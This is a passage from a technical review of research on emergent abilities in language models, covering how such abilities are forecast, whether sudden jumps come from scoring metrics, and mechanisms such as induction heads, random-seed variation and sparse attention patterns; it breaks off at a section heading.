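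To forecast an ability that small models lack, researchers need a measurement that still varies when the score is zero. The most direct way to get one is to allow more attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. If p is 1 in 10,000, a test with one attempt will almost always give zero, but enough attempts will show that the model is better than one that succeeds 1 time in 100,000. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a 2024 method called PassUntil, which samples answers until one is right. This requires many samples when success is very rare. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) instead fixes the number of attempts k and forecasts pass@k, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

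Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning. They found that training a small model on examples of a task moves the start of improvement towards weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They then fitted a second formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

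E = k · (log D)^α + C

Reducing D to the small number of examples in a few-shot prompt gives a forecast for a model that has not been fine-tuned. The researchers fitted these formulas to partly trained OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto studied existing models instead of training new ones. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation, with the first, a kind of general ability, accounting for nearly 80%. Within each family, these dimensions rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, but some families get more ability from the same compute. Putting all the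 models on one scale of ability gave the team dozens of data points, compared with about five in earlier studies. On four tasks that Wei's team had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves.

The newest method gives small models part of the answer. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested language models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while revealing varying amounts of a worked solution. They showed only the beginning, hid random words, or let a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution influence the choice of each token. Their main test used Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored 2% or less. With half the words of the solution visible, every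 model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%.

More help turned out to act much like more scale, so the team fitted both in one formula:

accuracy = max(F, l + (A − l) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, and H is the amount of help. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, l and A are the bottom and top of the fitted curve, and F is a floor for models too weak to score. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working without help.

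The table compares how far these methods reached. One entry, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), extrapolates accuracy directly from compute but excludes any run less than 5 points above chance, so its method applies only to abilities that have already appeared.

| Source | What the forecast relies on | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
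| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Repeated attempts | About 100 times the compute for 1 or 100 attempts; about 30 times for 10,000 | About 10% of the true value for 1 or 100 attempts; much larger for 10,000 |
| Snell and colleagues | Fine-tuned small models | 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on grammar (CoLA), 1.9 on CommonsenseQA | Within 0.1 of the loss at which improvement began |
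| Ruan and colleagues | Other benchmark scores | From models up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to 30 stronger ones | Much lower than when forecasting from compute |
| *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* | Accuracy already above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Under 3 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Worked solutions and a teacher model | 1,000 times the compute on GSM8K | Within 3 points of the true 25.9% |

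Snell's method predicts the shortest distance ahead, and its margin for error is wide. Under the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's team, a difference of 0.1 in loss near GPT-3's level corresponds roughly to a threefold difference in compute. This suggests that a forecast could count as successful even if its error were almost as large as the distance it predicted ahead. When the method used all the data from the small models, its errors were well below 0.1. Snell and colleagues also forecast that LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't test this forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

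In a more demanding test, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts held up. But the method needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so it mostly predicts one ability from others. To forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to extrapolate those scores from compute. Also, some of the models used to fit the curves already scored slightly above chance on the tasks.

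The thousandfold forecast by van Adrichem's team is the strongest evidence against the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. Snell and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only for abilities those models already showed. The Delphi result spans the same gap in compute for an ability that the small models almost entirely lacked. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints fell 13 points short, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Wei and colleagues were therefore right that extrapolating from raw scores fails.

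The Delphi result covers only one benchmark and one model family, and the researchers already had the large model's score. It also depended on training several copies of most models with different random seeds. Forecasts from different sets of small models were off by an average of 3.3 points with the extra copies and 10.2 without them. On a wider range of models and harder tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case with only two small models to fit, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

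Hints also require problems with known, readable solutions. The most accurate version needs a teacher model that can already do the task when given the answer and that splits text into the same tokens as the model being tested. These requirements are easy to meet for school maths but much harder to meet for abilities that no system has yet.

### Why many trends remain irregular

Most forecasting studies choose tasks whose results follow a recognisable curve, so their success may not carry over to tasks in general. The 39% figure from Lourie and colleagues helps correct for this selection, but it measures how well a curve fits existing results, not how well it forecasts new ones. They also found that small changes to an experiment can alter the trend. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down as scale increased in one set of experiments, but improved smoothly in another that differed in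 details such as the number of answer choices. Measuring loss on code instead of web text could even reverse which training data looked better.

A flexible predictor may work better for such shapes. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the past scores and token-by-token losses of public models, without assuming any particular curve. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. The network helps most when a model's earlier scores already contain some pattern.

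Part of the irregularity may come from poorly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings per size, they saw no law. It became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These laws predict loss, and to link loss to ability, the team relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their training data are the same. They warn that small errors still build up when researchers extrapolate.

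All these methods start with a task someone has already chosen to measure. Ganguli and colleagues describe a different kind of surprise, in which nobody knows about an ability until a user happens to ask for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players discovered that with the right inputs the model would discuss any subject. Better curves can't predict such abilities, because there are no test scores to fit them to.

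## Whether the jumps come from the way ability is scored

Several of the forecasting methods work because a score of zero can hide progress. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) went further and argued that many reported jumps come from the choice of score, while the models themselves improve gradually. The BIG-Bench team had already noticed that accuracy on a task could rise sharply while the loss on its answers changed smoothly. The 2023 paper turned this observation into a formula and tested its predictions.

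### How gradual progress can look like a jump

The argument begins with scaling laws. It assumes that a model's loss on each token of the right answer falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as a power law:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, with α negative

Because loss is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, that probability is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

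exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, it averages about L(1 − p), so the same improvement in p lowers it by the same amount whether the model is weak or strong.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number wrong out of 5 | All 5 right | All 20 right |
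|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% | 82% |

Raising p, the probability that each token is correct, from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to accuracy on five-token answers, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. On 20-token answers, accuracy stays close to zero until p is near 0.9.

Small tests make the effect look stronger. A model with p = 0.3 would solve 0.24% of five-token problems, so it would score exactly zero on a 200-problem test about six times in ten. Wide gaps between model sizes, as in the GPT-3 family, have a similar effect.

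Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is usually a single choice. Here the model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case with a hidden score Z, which improves gradually with scale s, and a threshold τ that it has to pass:

A(s) = probability that Z(s) > τ

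On a single question, the result flips from wrong to right at one point, however slowly Z rises. But a whole benchmark jumps only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same scale. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, they cross at different scales and the average score rises gradually. A threshold on each question is therefore not enough to explain a sudden rise on a broad exam such as MMLU.

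The p^L argument also assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer's team acknowledged is not really true. It assumes too that loss on the few tokens that answer an arithmetic problem falls as smoothly as average loss does, and it might not.

### GPT-3's arithmetic rescored

The first test used the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two worked examples and a new problem, either multiplying two-digit numbers or adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance instead, performance improved smoothly with model size.

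They also generated more test problems to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. All the models did better than chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

This is good evidence that exact match concealed partial skill in small models, but weaker evidence that the skill grew smoothly. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next one, and the experiment includes no models in between.

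The original GPT-3 results include one more model in that gap, with 13 billion parameters, and the formula doesn't remove the jump in these results. If a three-digit sum has three independent digits, p, the accuracy on each digit, is the cube root of the overall accuracy. For the six models up to 6.7 billion parameters, p is between 0.13 and 0.21, not far above the 0.1 expected from random digits. It is 0.44 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. These values are rough, because digits depend on each other through carrying and the six smaller models got only 4 to 18 of 2,000 problems right. Still, they suggest that accuracy on individual digits also rose quickly once it started to rise.

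### Which scores show jumps on BIG-Bench

For most other models with reported jumps, Schaeffer's team had no access to the outputs, so they analysed published results. If abilities really appear suddenly, they reasoned, the jumps should show up under any reasonable score. To find candidates automatically, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

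A curve gets a high value on this measure if it is flat except for one large rise, and the value is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. By this measure, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei labelled by hand, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list.

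These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench used each score. A score used on most tasks would account for most of the jumps even if scoring had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that some apparent jumps will occur by chance, because over 200 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations to search.

A better test is to change the score while keeping the model and the task the same. LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers rescored tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better.

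### Jumps made on purpose in vision networks

If scoring can create jumps, a change in scoring should produce one in models where nobody had seen any. The researchers tested this on image networks because they knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in vision models.

The researchers first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of photographs. Reconstruction error fell steadily as the networks got larger. They then defined a score as the share of test images with an error below a cutoff such as 0.003. Under this score, small networks seemed unable to reconstruct images at all, and the ability appeared abruptly in larger ones.

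Two further experiments used the p^L effect. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size when scored on each image separately, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when scored on getting every image in a sequence right. Convolutional networks, an older type of image network, gave the same result on sets of handwritten digits. A test that requires every frame of a generated video to be correct could compound errors similarly.

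These experiments show that a score can make steady progress look like a jump. They can't show that this happened in language models, because the researchers chose the cutoffs and the set sizes to produce the effect. The paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that the mirage exists only because of the programmers' choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

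### What the 2022 paper had already plotted

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. For six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's results jumped, they plotted its loss on the correct answers alongside the usual scores. Models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to zero or to random guessing, but their loss was already improving. So both sides agreed from the start that small models make progress that accuracy doesn't show.

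Researchers disagreed about how much the scoring explains. On the three tasks that required written answers, such as unscrambling words, Wei's team saw an "elbow" in the loss, a change in how fast it improved, at the point where exact-match accuracy began to rise sharply. The scoring explanation doesn't predict this change. The earlier part of the loss curve also gave no indication of where the elbow would come, so a developer who sees a small model improving can't tell from that how much further it has to go.

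Wei and colleagues also tried scores that give partial credit, including BLEU and a similar measure called ROUGE. Three tasks still showed jumps under every score they tried. However, partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. The appendix to the mirage paper shows that BLEU and ROUGE are far from linear. In simulations, both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it counts matching runs of four words.

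The choice of questions mattered too. One of Wei's three multiple-choice tasks had only 32 questions, so one more right answer raised the score by about 3 percentage points.

### Chance baselines and loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the most direct challenge to the mirage argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of size.

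On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and in Chinese), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. None of the 28 smaller models, each trained on up to 500 billion tokens, clearly improved on any of these four.

The scoring method can't easily explain this difference. RACE, a reading test, and MMLU both use multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, but scores on RACE rose from the beginning. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since the answers to RACE questions are in a passage the model has just read, while MMLU requires knowledge from many subjects.

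Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability given to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, as the mirage paper would predict, but they argue that this improvement did not reflect a better ability to answer the questions.

Two models that ignore the questions can get different Brier scores on a four-option test where each letter is right equally often. One model is always certain that the answer is A. Its score is 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise (1 for the probability given to A, and 1 for the probability missing from the right option). A is right a quarter of the time, so the average is 1.5. The other model gives each option a probability of 0.25, so its score is always (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, though both models have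 an accuracy of 25%. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues applied this to the LaMDA results in which jumps had disappeared. They inferred from the size of the published values that Schaeffer's team had divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smaller models' scores would then have improved smoothly because the models became less confident in their guesses. Wei's team had similarly observed that larger versions of LaMDA gave less extreme probabilities.

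Edit distance has the same problem. A model that learns to write numbers of the right length will reduce its edit distance on sums, even if it hasn't learned to add. Interpreting a smooth curve therefore requires knowing what score a model would get just by getting the format right.

Du and colleagues proposed defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the loss at the threshold, performance above chance is zero for any loss L greater than η and rises as L falls below it. This also explains why abilities seem to appear at a particular size. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N:

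L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

The value of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and on the training text, and the training text also moved the threshold in Snell's comparison of two OpenLLaMA versions. Du and colleagues used continuous scores only on the two exams. They scored the maths problems by exact match, so errors that compound over several steps could still explain the flat stretch in the maths results.

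These results support only part of the original idea of emergence. On MMLU and C-Eval, the weaker models do seem to lack the ability, by every scoring method the researchers tried. But once the loss falls below the threshold, scores rise gradually instead of jumping.

### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast

Schaeffer returned to the subject with a different team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They studied five model families on twelve benchmarks, looking at each question separately, and found that a continuous score doesn't always make multiple-choice results predictable.

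Calculating accuracy takes several steps. The model first gives the right answer a probability among everything it could write next. The tester then rescales the probabilities of the right answer and the other options on offer so that they add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice. At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute, using a correlation that is 1 if the result always rises with compute.

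On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, only 40% did. Switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

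The cause is how models divide probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a four-option question. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6. A developer who could predict the 0.4 exactly would still not know whether the model would answer correctly.

This uncertainty also doesn't cancel out over many questions. As compute increases, the probabilities of wrong options tend to rise along with that of the right one, probably because larger models get better at recognising plausible answers. But for the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by many orders of magnitude. Forecasting accuracy would therefore require predicting the probability of every option on every question, and Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team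 left open whether anyone can do that reliably.

This explains a pattern in Wei's 2022 plots, in which LaMDA's probabilities for right and wrong answers moved together across the smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Du and colleagues raised a related objection to another analysis of BIG-Bench, which had found smooth improvement on almost all tasks by measuring only the probability of right answers. A model can assign the right answer a higher probability without getting any better at choosing it.

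Continuous scores are still useful for some forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes DataDecide, a 2025 experiment with 25 sets of pretraining text. Scores based on probabilities made results on MMLU, HellaSwag and three other benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute. But DataDecide was designed to help developers choose between training datasets, which requires predicting which of two models will do better. This is easier than predicting the scale at which accuracy will start to rise.

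### Which score matters

On some tasks, a partly correct answer is useless. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Exact match measures what users care about on these tasks, so the sharp rise in p^L reflects a real change in how useful the model is. Although the underlying improvement is gradual, the model goes from failing nearly every time to succeeding most of the time.

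A translation or a summary, by contrast, can contain a clumsy phrase and still serve its purpose. Edit distance can also mislead. If each digit is a token and the right sum is 5,832, it gives 5,833 and 1,832 the same score, although one is off by 1 and the other by 4,000. The mirage paper concedes that the best score depends on what people want, and the researchers knew of no studies of whether human judgements of quality have thresholds.

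The choice of score also affects comparisons between models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the score itself may make one group of models seem to be catching up with another or falling behind. In the p^L table, a model with p = 0.9 is 9 percentage points behind one with p = 0.99 on single tokens, but 70 points behind on 20-token answers. Both figures are accurate, so an analyst has to decide which one fits the intended use.

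Developers may need one score for forecasting and another for deciding whether a model is good enough to use. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend forecasting with linear or continuous scores, or with a very large number of test problems if the score must be exact match. A forecast made with a different score then has to be converted into the one used for the decision. This can work for written answers if exact-match accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the accuracy per token and L is the answer's length in tokens. It is harder for multiple-choice questions, because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options.

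### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now broadly accept that the choice of score produces some, but not all, of the reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reaches this conclusion. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal activity. *Agentic Large Language Models*, also from autumn 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

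*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that on some tests, models switch abruptly back and forth during pretraining, which it calls "mode-hopping". To check whether scoring caused the switches, the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the switches remained. This measure includes the wrong answer, so it avoids the objection Du's team raised to looking at right answers alone. On ten common benchmarks, though, the same models' performance was stable.

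Much of this newer evidence concerns changes during a single training run, whereas the original dispute was about differences between smaller and larger models. The two are connected if loss determines ability, as Du and colleagues found, but a sudden change during training doesn't by itself show that abilities appear suddenly as models get larger. Berti and colleagues note that some jumps also persist as differences between training runs with different random seeds.

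Barez and colleagues also argue that both sides have relied too heavily on the shape of benchmark curves, because the scoring method can make a curve abrupt and a smooth curve can hide a reorganisation inside the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that, before calling an ability emergent, researchers use a continuous score where possible, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for internal measures that change before the score does. Barez and colleagues consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

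## How networks come to learn an ability suddenly

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. Early in training, every model with more than one layer suddenly developed induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. In the same short period, these models became much better at using their context.

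### Induction heads

Suppose the input is "zup mek tol zup", where each made-up word is one token. The natural guess for the next token is "mek", because "mek" followed "zup" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "mek" now holds a record that "zup" came before it, and the position of "tol" holds a record that "mek" did.
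2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the latest token, "zup", with these records. The record at "mek" matches, so the head draws its information from that position.
3. The head copies the token at that position, which makes "mek" more probable as the next token.

Once the model has added "mek", the same steps raise the probability of "tol", so the two heads can reproduce a long passage. The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that were not in the training data. The mechanism normally needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

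Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning more broadly than the GPT-3 team had. They compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th to see how much the extra context helped. The difference was below 0.15 until a model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. In the large models, this increase came 1% to 2% of the way through training.

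After the window, the difference stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, and it was about the same in small and large models. GPT-3's gains from examples, by contrast, often grew with model size, so the formation of induction heads can't fully explain them. The measure may also hide later progress, because loss on the 50th token keeps falling during training, and keeping the loss on the 500th token 0.4 lower probably gets harder.

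Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. One-layer models never formed them and never improved much. A change to the architecture then let a head match on a blend of each token and the one before it, so induction heads no longer required a second layer. With this change, one-layer models improved, and deeper ones improved earlier. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads after training removed almost all in-context learning.

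The evidence for large models is weaker. The team didn't disable heads in its largest models and had only about 15 training snapshots of each. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers might also have formed during the same part of training. In a 13-billion-parameter model, though, some heads that met the strict definition did more than copy. One matched words between English, French and German sentences. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0", in which the first word was a month or a colour, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

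*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the most influential heads on few-shot prompts focus on the answers in the examples but don't behave like induction heads on random repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats these heads and induction heads as distinct but correlated mechanisms.

When the change happens depends on the training set-up. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the batch size (the amount of text processed per training step), the context length and how often pairs of tokens repeat, and all three affected when induction heads formed. The heads formed after fewer training tokens with smaller batches and shorter contexts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that longer contexts slow their formation.

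### Why identical training runs can differ

Induction heads formed in every multi-layer model that Anthropic tested, but other abilities depend partly on luck. A number called the random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it processes its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the seed.

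At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of runs scoring above 20% rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those runs, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at a single size.

To see how this happens, suppose that every failed run scores 0%, every successful run scores 90%, and the chance of success rises steadily over six model sizes.

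| Model size | Chance of success | Mean score | Median score | One run per size, first set | One run per size, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 45% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean over many runs rises gradually with size, although no single run scores 41%. The median jumps when the chance of success passes one half. A developer who trains one model per size will see a single clean jump about 40% of the time, and it could come at any of the five steps between sizes. In nearly all the other sets of runs, the scores go up and down, as in the second set in the table. Single runs can also give a smooth slope if they all come from the successful group and that group's scores rise with size. On a second task, counting,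 Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave a sharp jump and others a nearly straight line.

Most scaling studies train each model size only once because large runs are expensive. The GPT-3 study did the same, so nobody knows whether a second 13-billion-parameter run would have had the same arithmetic scores.

The smallest model that can learn a task may be much smaller than the one that usually does. On the addition task, some runs succeeded once the model had three layers or, with the depth fixed, two attention heads per layer, but most succeeded only when the model was larger. There still seems to be a real minimum, since one-layer models never learned to count beyond their training length, however wide they were.

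Random variation can make larger models look worse. As the counting models got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose again. Successful runs kept improving with width, but they became less common for a while. Some of the irregular benchmark trends that Lourie and colleagues described could have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this.

Zhao and colleagues also rescored the addition models by the highest loss on any token of the right answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't fully explain them.

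To test larger models without training them from scratch, they took the Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training. They used 80 seeds and a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam:

- With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero.
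- With 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher.
- The 1.5-billion-parameter model did this consistently with only 10%.

The loss on the answers was clustered too, while the ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. So you can't predict from a run's training loss which group it will end up in, which complicates the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss have about equal scores. But the main split on MMLU was between models that answered in the required format and models that didn't. The experiment also used partly erased models that were relearning a skill, so it is weaker evidence about how a new model first gains knowledge.

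In a grammar test, the team trained models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, three-layer models scored around 70%, and few applied either rule consistently. Six-layer models were more consistent, and most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

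### Attention patterns as the missing piece

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for the point in training when an ability appears. They used Pythia, an open family of language models with copies, called checkpoints, saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten random seeds.

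One task gave the model a string ending in 9, then the same string without its last digit, and checked whether the model's most likely next token was 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average. The same was true of three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out that a sentence in which John gives Mary something should end with "Mary".

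In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints. They then took one head's attention pattern, which is how much the head draws on each preceding token, from the later checkpoint and imposed it on the earlier one. They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much the probability of the right token rose.

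Imposing the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, even though all the other weights came from the model that still failed. On the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in an induction head, and both were necessary. The rest of the network could already use the right information once these heads supplied it.

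This is causal evidence, but only about the last step before the ability appeared. It doesn't show that attention was the only obstacle earlier in training. Later checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks. Each main test used a single prompt, and different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times, although the important heads overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict. The models were small and the skills simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for more sophisticated abilities.

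### Why some patterns take so long to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern to compare a model's attention with. Baherwani and colleagues therefore trained transformers on two artificial tasks where they knew the correct pattern.

In the first task, the model is given a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and has to produce a second row of the same length. Each output cell depends on a fixed subset of the input cells, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to discover which cells are in each subset. With 16 cells and subsets of three, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the subset for another output cell. Models trained with different seeds found the subsets in different orders.

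The difficulty depended on the length of the row and how many of its cells mattered. With 8 cells, the models learned subsets of any size. With 16, subsets of about half the cells were the hardest. With 32, the models learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless the subset was a single cell or the whole row. The number of possible subsets roughly explains this pattern. There are 560 ways to choose 3 cells out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and only one way to choose all 16. For 16 cells out of 32, there are about 600 million.

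The second task used cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change over time. A cell's next colour depends only on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours, under one of 256 rules that the model has to infer from earlier rows. The right attention pattern is simple here, but longer rows still delayed the first progress. With 512 cells per row, no model made any progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right cells, progress began after about 100 steps at every length. The number of rules and colours had little effect on the delay unless the task became too hard to learn.

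These results suggest a reason larger models learn such skills earlier. On both tasks, adding attention heads lowered the final loss, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a pattern separately. More heads would then mean more chances to find it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports 48 heads in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 384 in the 410-million-parameter one. But larger models differ in other ways too, and position-based patterns, like those in these tasks, may be learned differently from content-based ones, such as induction.

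### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

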